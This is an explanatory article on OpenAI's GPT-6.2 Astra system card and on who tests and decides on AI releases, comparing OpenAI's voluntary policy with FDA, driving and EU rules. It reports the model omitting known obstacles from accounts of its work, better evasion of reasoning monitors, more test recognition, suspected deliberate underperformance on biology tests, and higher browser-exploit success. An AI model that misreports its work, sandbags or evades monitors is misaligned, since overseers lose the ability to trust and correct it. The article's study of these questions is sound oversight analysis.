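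OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety report for this release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), compares it with GPT‑6 Astra, the version the public was using. This is the right baseline because a comparison with the version OpenAI scrapped could have shown an improvement even if the new model was worse than the one in use.

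The table combines results reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) with passages of the card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT‑6.2 Astra compared with GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine | Succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% |
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
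| Reporting its own work | More likely to omit obstacles it knew about |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted what it refuses |
| Recognising tests | More signs of recognition |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Permitted cybersecurity work | Less useful |

The card covers more than the model's strengths, but many of its results are hard to call simply better or worse. The 22-point rise in successful exploits is useful to people who secure browsers but dangerous if criminals use the model. The increase would also make it hard to argue under the EU Code that GPT‑6.2 Astra is "similarly safe" to GPT‑6 Astra on cyberattacks. OpenAI responded to the risk with stricter limits on what the model will help with. Infobae reports that the company acknowledges these limits also restrict some legitimate security research.

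The omitted obstacles are the most awkward result because OpenAI had shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra partly for giving inaccurate accounts of its work. A rule that allowed no loss on any metric would have blocked GPT‑6.2 Astra too. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause, and it may have judged this loss to be smaller or less harmful. If OpenAI had published a margin for acceptable losses, outsiders could check whether it had held both models to the same standard.

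The similar alignment scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the new model showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, but recognising a test can also make a model look worse.

Outside testers' results sometimes differed from those of OpenAI. Its own tests of biological capabilities showed little progress since GPT‑6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, but the groups may have measured different skills. A developer who relied on one set of results would have missed the disagreement.

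OpenAI had accepted a known loss before, when it released GPT‑6 Astra in September. It acknowledged that the model was less "monitorable" than GPT‑5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning was less useful for detecting bad behaviour. The company added automatic monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. Such a safeguard can justify a release despite a failed guardrail, but only if someone tests the model and the safeguard together. In this case, the loss made the model's written reasoning, one of the things a monitor relies on, less useful.

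A model can do harm while only the company's staff have it, so decisions about internal use matter as well as decisions about public release. Before extending internal use of GPT‑6.2 Astra in its programming tool Codex, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitor that can stop the model's tasks.

### Who tests, who decides and what is binding

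| | FDA change plan | Automated driving | EU reference rule | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The unmodified device | Human drivers in the regulations, earlier systems under GAMAB | A reference model accepted as safe | The model in public use |
| Criteria | Set for each planned change | Several kinds of evidence at Waymo | Four conditions, all required | Many tests, weighed by the company |
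| Adversarial testing | If the plan includes it | Difficult traffic scenarios | Required by the AI Act | By staff and outside groups |
| Who assesses | FDA reviews the plan, the manufacturer runs the tests | The company, plus authorities where approval is required | The developer, without outside evaluators if it qualifies | OpenAI, with some outside tests |
| Who can block | The manufacturer or the FDA | The company or the approval authority | The developer or the European Commission | OpenAI |
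| Legal force | Guidance voluntary, authorisation binding | Regulations binding where they apply, Waymo's method voluntary | Code voluntary, AI Act binding | Company policy voluntary |

OpenAI's release policy is voluntary, but the company has to comply with the AI Act when it offers its models in the EU. The Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, which is a stronger power than refusing to accept a developer's paperwork. The makers of many medical devices, by contrast, need the FDA's permission before they can sell them.

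Of the four approaches, the FDA's is closest to the furniture shop's written rule, because the criteria are set before the results are known. OpenAI's is better suited to unexpected problems, since the company doesn't have to predict every change in a model's behaviour. However, the same company chooses the tests, interprets them and gains from a launch. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT‑6.2 Astra. The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra shows that such a company can still reject its own model, but one rejection is little evidence of how it would decide under greater pressure.

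Independent testing helps less if the tester can't stop a release. UK AISI tested GPT‑6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.
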